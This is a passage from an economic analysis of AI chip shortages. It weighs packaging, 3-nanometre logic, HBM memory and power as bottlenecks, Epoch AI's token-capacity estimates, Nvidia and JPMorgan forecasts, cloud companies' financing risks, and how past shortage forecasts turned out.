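TSMC has expanded packaging faster than planned. According to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), equipment makers expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to pass 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from about 70,000 a year earlier and above the original plan of 110,000. The target for 2027 is at least 200,000. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), so packaging is probably the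 quickest of the three parts to expand.

Sources disagree on how short packaging still is. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce estimate that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and concludes that HBM had replaced packaging as the limit. But on TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He said this while welcoming a rival technology from Intel, which makes the admission more believable. Both accounts can be right, since a 10% gap is still a shortage.

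Counting wafers also overstates future growth in the number of accelerators. TSMC now makes packages with five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing packages with nine times that area, according to 张. If every customer moved to the larger size, each accelerator would use 1.8 times as much wafer area, and 200,000 wafers would yield fewer accelerators than 130,000 do now. But each accelerator would have more computing power.

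### The squeeze on 3-nanometre logic

Logic became much scarcer in 2026 because product schedules clashed. TrendForce explains that AI chips moved from TSMC's 4-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved from 3 nanometres to 2. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC, and companies settle most chip designs one to three years ahead, so few customers could go elsewhere.

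Wei had already said in late 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, as Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025) reported. Customers who exaggerate their orders may have inflated that figure. But TSMC's investment since then supports its claim of a shortage. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, yet it is now building more 3-nanometre factories. 张 reports that production is planned to start in the first half of 2027 at one in Tainan, in the third quarter of 2027 in Arizona, and in 2028 in Japan and at a second new one in Tainan.

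Until then, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. This helps supply Nvidia's new Rubin chips, but some of the gain may be offset by fewer of the older Blackwell chips, which use the 5-nanometre family. More 3-nanometre capacity should free up as phone chips move to the 2-nanometre process, where TSMC expects to more than double its yearly capacity in 2027.

Expensive memory could also free some logic chip capacity if it makes phones so costly that people buy fewer. There is little sign of this yet. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose 10% in the third.

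### Power and grid connections

Power is the hardest limit to judge, because it varies so much by place. Akimitsu notes that the electricity grid can't connect new supply quickly, and a site waiting for a connection can't use the chips its owner has bought. Meanwhile, a company with spare power in Texas may be waiting for chips.

The most direct evidence comes from TSMC. Besides the good results of its data-centre checks, it reported in October that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power and customers' finances (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). TSMC had a reason to be reassuring, since Asian chip shares were falling that day, partly over doubts about whether AI companies could pay for their plans. But it also wants to avoid idle factories, which gives it a strong reason to judge demand correctly.

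What owners do with older chips is a rough check on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If powered buildings were much scarcer, owners would replace old accelerators with new ones that do more work per watt. In November, however, SpaceX was looking for new customers to rent 50,000 old H200s from 2027. SpaceX is only one owner, but its plan fits TSMC's account.

### Which limit matters most now

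As of early December 2026, chip supply seems to limit compute more than power does. Memory and 3-nanometre logic are probably the tightest parts, with packaging close behind. The evidence is strongest for memory, where buyers are paying several times what they paid a year earlier. The evidence for logic and packaging comes mainly from TSMC and its suppliers. TSMC avoids sudden price increases, so its prices are a weaker sign of shortages. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were still in short supply.

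HBM and logic both seem to be limiting supply. If HBM were the only limit, Nvidia would have little use for extra 3-nanometre wafers and TSMC's queue should shrink, which doesn't seem to have happened. Nor does unused HBM seem to have piled up and become cheaper, as it should if logic were the only limit. The queue may overstate demand, though, because some customers may be ordering wafers just to keep their place in it.

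Each new accelerator needs HBM that Nvidia has tested and approved, and TechSoda's note argues that this approval matters more than the suppliers' capacity. But approval mainly decides which supplier gets the order. Nvidia approved three suppliers for Rubin in June 2026, and all three are sold out, so only more production can increase the number of accelerators.

When several inputs are almost equally scarce, expanding only one of them adds little output. If there is enough logic for 100,000 accelerators, HBM for 103,000 and packaging for 105,000, doubling the supply of logic raises output by only 3%.

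### Whether changing limits explain repeated shortages

Changes in the scarcest part of the supply chain better explain why a shortage lasts than why it returns. In the invented example, customers who want 180,000 accelerators have enough after three expansions. If demand stayed at that level and suppliers kept their capacity, the shortage would not return. If demand grew so fast that customers were still short after each expansion, they would experience one long shortage with several causes.

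A shortage of one part doesn't show that compute is scarce, because some input is always in shortest supply, even in a glut. AI companies used almost all of the world's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, yet H100 rental prices were falling. They were lowest in late 2025, when HBM was already in very short supply. They fell again in November 2026 while memory prices were still rising.

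Needing more inputs makes shortages more likely, even if no supplier is especially cautious. If each of four inputs independently has a 50% chance of being sufficient, all four will be sufficient only one time in 16, so customers will be short about 94% of the time. In the earlier model of five two-year planning rounds, this makes one unbroken shortage much more likely, so the chance of at least two shortages with relief between them falls from 50% to about 17%. Real suppliers often make the same mistake because they watch many of the same orders, so the true effect is smaller.

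A shortage could return even without faster software, because adding capacity for a plentiful part earns little, and its makers may underinvest until it becomes the bottleneck. The memory makers' cuts in 2023 fit this pattern only partly, because they were a response to a glut of phone and PC memory, and it also took a surge in demand to cause the 2026 shortage.

Competition for 3-nanometre logic also came from product schedules rather than new software, though it would have mattered much less if AI companies had wanted fewer chips. Changes in which part of the supply chain was scarcest therefore explain much of the length and severity of the 2026 shortage, but little of why it began. A shortage still requires growing demand, but that demand could come from more people using the same models, even if software doesn't improve faster than hardware.

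## Forecasts of shortage and surplus for 2027 and after

Most forecasters expect AI chips to stay scarce through 2027. A surplus is most plausible starting in 2028, when new factories open and growth in cloud companies' spending may slow. Neither forecast is very reliable, because analysts have been much better at predicting how many chips factories will make than how much compute customers will want.

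### Epoch AI's estimate of a crunch

Epoch AI, which does not sell chips, has made the most explicit forecast. In May 2026 it estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate each second and compared that with how many tokens people might want. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300, Nvidia's main Blackwell systems, was running Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of these GPUs existed, providing roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

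Because reading prompts mostly takes arithmetic and writing answers mostly takes memory traffic, providers overlap the two, and idle arithmetic units start on the next prompts while the memory is busy with answers. The time for a batch is therefore whichever total is longer. If *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, a rack of 72 GPUs needs about

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

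The rack spends the 869 milliseconds reading the model's parameters from memory about a thousand times, once for each token of the answer. With 870 users, both totals come to about 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates about 670,000 tokens a second.

Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and concluded that in practice chips reach about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Its final estimate was 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or 20 billion a second for all the Blackwell systems.

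Long prompts reduce the number of tokens the chips can write. A coding agent may read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and for that kind of work the same chips could write only 500 million tokens a second, one-fortieth as many. The prompt is 16 times as long, and each token in it also takes more work because the model compares it with all the tokens before it.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers worldwide, but that includes prompts. At eight tokens read for each one written, fewer than 600 million of those are written, and the Blackwell chips could supply many times that number. Epoch AI also considered demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300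 a day on AI. At those rates, about 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second.

At Epoch AI's yearly growth rates of 3.4 times for supply and roughly 10 times for demand, demand catches up after

ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4) years

The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's figures, treating them all as figures for the end of 2025.

| Prompt length | Tokens the chips could write per second | Demand catches up, if it began at 200 million | Demand catches up, if it began at 4 billion |
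|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | Spring 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | Early 2029 | Spring 2026 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Late 2026 | Already eight times supply |

The estimated dates run from some that have already passed to 2030, so the estimate supports a "near" crunch only if agents with long prompts account for a large share of use. Counting the world's other chips would delay each date by up to ten months, but developers also need many chips for training.

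The growth rate for demand has a more serious problem, which is that Epoch AI based it on the number of tokens that Google and other providers actually processed. To process ten times as many tokens, providers had to increase supply tenfold, and they did so with smaller models and better software as well as new chips. The analysis therefore compares tenfold growth in tokens from any model with 3.4-fold growth in tokens from one fixed model. Epoch AI acknowledges that it leaves out efficiency gains.

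Events since May have matched half of the forecast. GPU rental prices roughly doubled by early November, consistent with a compute crunch. But Epoch AI also expected access to the best models to become more expensive, whereas Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half between August and November.

### Nvidia's outlook

In August 2026 Nvidia gave a rare forecast for the whole of its next financial year, which ends in January 2028. Martin reported that its finance chief, Colette Kress, said revenue would double based on customers' forecasts, but that the company expected it to grow about 70% because suppliers couldn't make enough. Memory was the main limit. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the year ending January 2027, so the difference between 70% and 100% growth was about $123 billion.

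The shortfall is a large sum, but only 15% of what customers said they wanted. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and at that pace new supply would cover it in about two months.

Nvidia's outlook improved slightly in November, when it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and Kress raised the growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). On December 1 she repeated the forecast and said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*). If customers still want twice as much as this year, the shortfall would now be 12.5% of demand.

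Revenue growth may also understate growth in supply if chip prices fall. 王 (2026), in *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求*, a note for the broker BOCOM International, expects the average price of a Rubin chip to fall from about $59,000 in 2026 to $49,000 in 2027. The note also reports that Nvidia's managers have indicated GPU shipments could double in 2027.

Nvidia has backed the forecast with its own money. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At Nvidia's recent profit margins and forecast growth, $390 billion would cover about two years of production costs. The supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia could have sounded optimistic without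 taking on that risk, so it probably believes the forecast, but the commitments could still prove too large.

### Why customers' forecasts may be too high

Customers who expect rationing ask for more than they need, as HP's resellers did, and a small amount of over-ordering could account for Nvidia's whole shortfall. If customers need 170 units and expect Nvidia to fill 85% of requests, they will ask for 200. If Nvidia can make 170, it will report a shortage even though every customer will get what it needs.

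A laboratory may also order twice, reserving Google's TPUs in case it can't get enough GPUs. Memory buyers have an even stronger reason to exaggerate their orders. *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (EconoTimes, 2026) links to another EconoTimes report that Micron's customers were receiving only about half the DRAM they requested. The head of Micron's Japanese memory business expected the market to tighten further in 2027 and 2028.

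Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own finances. Martin reports that Nvidia increasingly uses its financial strength to turn demand from AI laboratories and other influential buyers into sales. By late October it had committed $102 billion to cloud companies and data-centre leases.

JPMorgan estimates that cloud providers hold only two to three weeks' supply of AI chips, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the 2018 downturn, which is evidence against hoarding. Low inventories don't rule out exaggerated requests, though, because requests that Nvidia never fills don't add to inventory.

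A count of spare stock may also miss chips waiting at unfinished data centres. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) reports that unfinished North American data centres have accumulated a large inventory of equipment for lack of power. If so, some buyers might slow their orders until they can use the equipment they have, which would ease the chip shortage without giving users any more compute.

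Dell's rivals and resellers see a real but uneven shortage. One reseller told Martin that some business customers waited 8 to 12 months for equipment. Another said that Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance. Exaggerated forecasts by some customers may partly offset caution by others, such as Anthropic, which deliberately reserves less compute than its growth would require.

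### How many chips are coming

The surplus forecast is based on the number of chips due in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Parekh quotes The Information using these figures, alongside SemiAnalysis's report of cooling rents, to explain why investors fear a glut.

JPMorgan's June forecast has chip shipments growing 43% in 2027, down from 61% in 2026, so it doesn't imply an unusual surge in supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which implies that the average chip became about 1.55 times as powerful in 2026. If the forecast is right and chips improve as much again in 2027, the computing power sold will grow about 2.2-fold, slightly less than in 2026.

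By October JPMorgan had raised its 2027 forecast to 26.4 million chips, according to 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. That would bring growth in computing power back to about 2.5-fold, if the estimate for 2026 still holds. Demand at current prices would have to grow just as fast to prevent a surplus. Since efficiency gains seem to add little to demand for chips, most of the growth in demand would have to come from new users and uses.

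Much of the increase will come from companies other than Nvidia. JPMorgan expects custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, to rise from 32% of shipments in 2025 to 56% in 2027. The broker GF Securities expects TPU shipments to almost double, from 4.5 million in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). Nvidia's chips can therefore remain scarce while compute as a whole becomes easier to get.

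JPMorgan doesn't forecast a glut in 2027. In late November it found no general sign of a peak in stocks, capacity or delivery times, and waits for wafers and packaging were getting longer. It expected no meaningful new capacity before early 2028. The bank was more cautious about memory, where suppliers have signed long-term contracts at fixed prices. It said the next three or four months would show whether a downturn was developing.

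The case for a surplus in 2028 is stronger. 王 expects accelerator shipments to grow 52% that year, from 34.5 million to 52.3 million, while TSMC's packaging capacity rises from 220,000 wafers a month to 270,000. But JPMorgan expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow only 9%, from $1.41 trillion in 2027 to $1.54 trillion in 2028 (李, 2026, *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*).

If both forecasts are right, cloud companies' spending per accelerator must fall by about 28%, or other buyers must pay for many of the chips. Cheaper memory or chips could lower spending per accelerator. Otherwise, either factories will make fewer accelerators than 王 expects or some accelerators will lack a buyer at the going price.

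### Whether buyers can keep paying

A company that wants more compute adds to demand only if it can pay for it. Cloud companies used to pay for their data centres mostly from the cash their businesses produced. As capital spending overtakes that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares or give less money to shareholders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Duprey reports that Alphabet raised about $70 billion by selling shares and debt, increased its long-term debt from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, and suspended share buybacks.

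The need to borrow can grow quickly. Suppose a company earns $100 billion in cash in 2026 and spends all of it on data centres. If its cash earnings grow 20% a year and its capital spending grows 48% in 2027, the rate JPMorgan forecasts for cloud companies, it must raise $28 billion from outside that year. If spending grows another 48% in 2028, the gap reaches $75 billion. If spending grows only 9% in 2028, the gap shrinks to $17 billion. Lenders' willingness to keep lending may therefore determine how many chips the company buys in 2028, even if its customers want more computing power.

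In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, equal to almost a third of JPMorgan's estimate of cloud capital spending that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread.

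By late November the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was almost 40% below its peak, and JPMorgan said valuations already assumed a downturn in 2028. Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month to November 17, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). That fall is poor evidence about chip demand, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month over his personal conduct. The board reinstated him ten days later.

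Lower share prices can also help bring about the downturn that investors fear. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy GPUs to rent out, each fell 11% in one day in late November. When their share prices fall, such companies raise less money from each new share they sell, so they can afford fewer GPUs. The largest cloud companies have other income and can keep buying for longer.

### Whether a slowdown in training would cut demand

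In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. Analysts saw no effect on hardware demand that week, and a reseller that sells to about 20 GPU cloud companies told Martin that these customers had not become more cautious. Nvidia raised its forecast two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

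Delays of this length would have little direct effect. If Anthropic, like OpenAI, used about half of its compute for research, the two companies' research took up 8–10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Even if both companies stopped all research and left those machines idle, that would free only as much compute as the world adds in four or five weeks. In practice, they would probably use many of the machines to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

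A long slowdown could matter much more, because new capabilities have been the main source of growth in demand. Laboratories that expected one might also cancel their chip reservations for 2028. The current proposals are much milder.

### Why the largest models could keep growing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes the middle view that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing before 2030. These models could keep growing even during a market-wide shortage, because training them uses only a small share of the world's compute and their developers can outbid most other customers.

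Frontier training compute grows about 5-fold a year, while Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run used 1% of the world's compute today and both trends continued for four years, the largest run would then use about 5%. Its developer could find enough chips throughout, even if start-ups and universities were paying twice as much for the few that remained. The largest models could therefore keep growing during a shortage, so their growth is weak evidence that compute is plentiful. A start-up's difficulty in renting 64 GPUs is also weak evidence that the leading laboratories will have to stop.

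### How earlier forecasts turned out

Bain's *After the Chip Shortage, Fears of a Capacity Glut Are Overblown* (2023) predicted that the post-pandemic surplus would not last, because growing demand usually absorbs spare chip capacity within a year or two. That was broadly right, but the article didn't mention AI chips, although buyers that year were waiting up to 11 months for an H100. It also argued that the industry's cycles had become milder, partly because memory accounted for a smaller share of investment, but three years later memory was at the centre of the shortage.

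Bain (2024) warned that a rise in demand of about 20% could cause an AI chip shortage, and named HBM and advanced packaging among the largest risks. It considered a doubling of demand for data-centre GPUs by 2026 a reasonable assumption, and calculated that makers of CoWoS packaging would then have to almost triple their capacity. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was on course to grow about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, yet packaging was still tight. Bain greatly underestimated demand, though it was right about the risk of a shortage and the parts involved.

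Forecasts of rents were worse. In late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling. If one-year contract rates had kept dropping by about 2% a month, as they had since early 2023, their midpoint would have been $1.54 an hour in March 2026 instead of $2.35. A start-up that had used the old trend to budget for 1,000 H100s for a year would have needed $7 million more than it had planned, an increase of about 50%.

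Analysts were more accurate about the number of GPUs. In 2025 JPMorgan expected Nvidia to ship 7.5 million in 2026, including 5.7 million of its new Rubin chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025). 王 now puts the total for roughly the same period at about 8 million, 6% higher. But Rubin was late, so Blackwells make up a larger share than expected. JPMorgan's forecast implied about a quarter, while I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* gives more than 70%.

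In a shortage, a forecast of chip shipments is mainly a forecast of how many chips factories can make. Analysts can estimate this months in advance from orders for wafers, packaging and memory. They have no similar way to estimate how many chips customers would have bought if more had been available.

Even forecasts of supply have needed large corrections. In January, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) predicted that the market for AI processors would pass $500 billion by 2028, a year earlier than TechInsights had expected. By October, Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was running at $430 billion a year, although that includes networking equipment and whole systems. I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* reported TrendForce's first forecast, that AI server shipments would grow by more than 20% in 2026. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26*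 later raised this to about 30.5%. The table lists these and other changes.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI server shipments, 2026 (TrendForce) | More than 20% | About 30.5% |
| AI accelerators shipped in 2027 (JPMorgan) | 23.3 million | 26.4 million |
| AI accelerators shipped in 2027 (王) | 29.1 million | 34.5 million |
| AI accelerators shipped in 2028 (王) | 40.5 million | 52.3 million |
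| Nvidia's revenue growth in the year to January 2028 (Nvidia) | 70% | 75% |

All five forecasts rose, but their errors are not independent, because analysts watch the same companies. 王 explicitly relied on chipmakers' guidance, which is based on customers' plans. If those customers are exaggerating their plans, every forecast in the table could be too high.

The forecasters also disagree about 2027, which is only weeks away. JPMorgan's figures imply that all manufacturers together will ship about 11.6 million GPUs that year, while 王 expects 16.2 million from Nvidia alone. Differences in what they count may explain part of the gap. Still, if two brokers can differ by 40% about chips that factories are already preparing to make, a supplier can't be very confident about demand in 2029, when a factory it approves today might open.

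This record supports premise 4, that suppliers can't foresee demand well enough to build ahead of it. Since ChatGPT's release, most errors have been underestimates, so a chipmaker that had added 20% to every forecast of AI demand would usually have done better. The same rule would have been a costly mistake in the summer of 2022, when Nvidia was writing off unsold GPUs.
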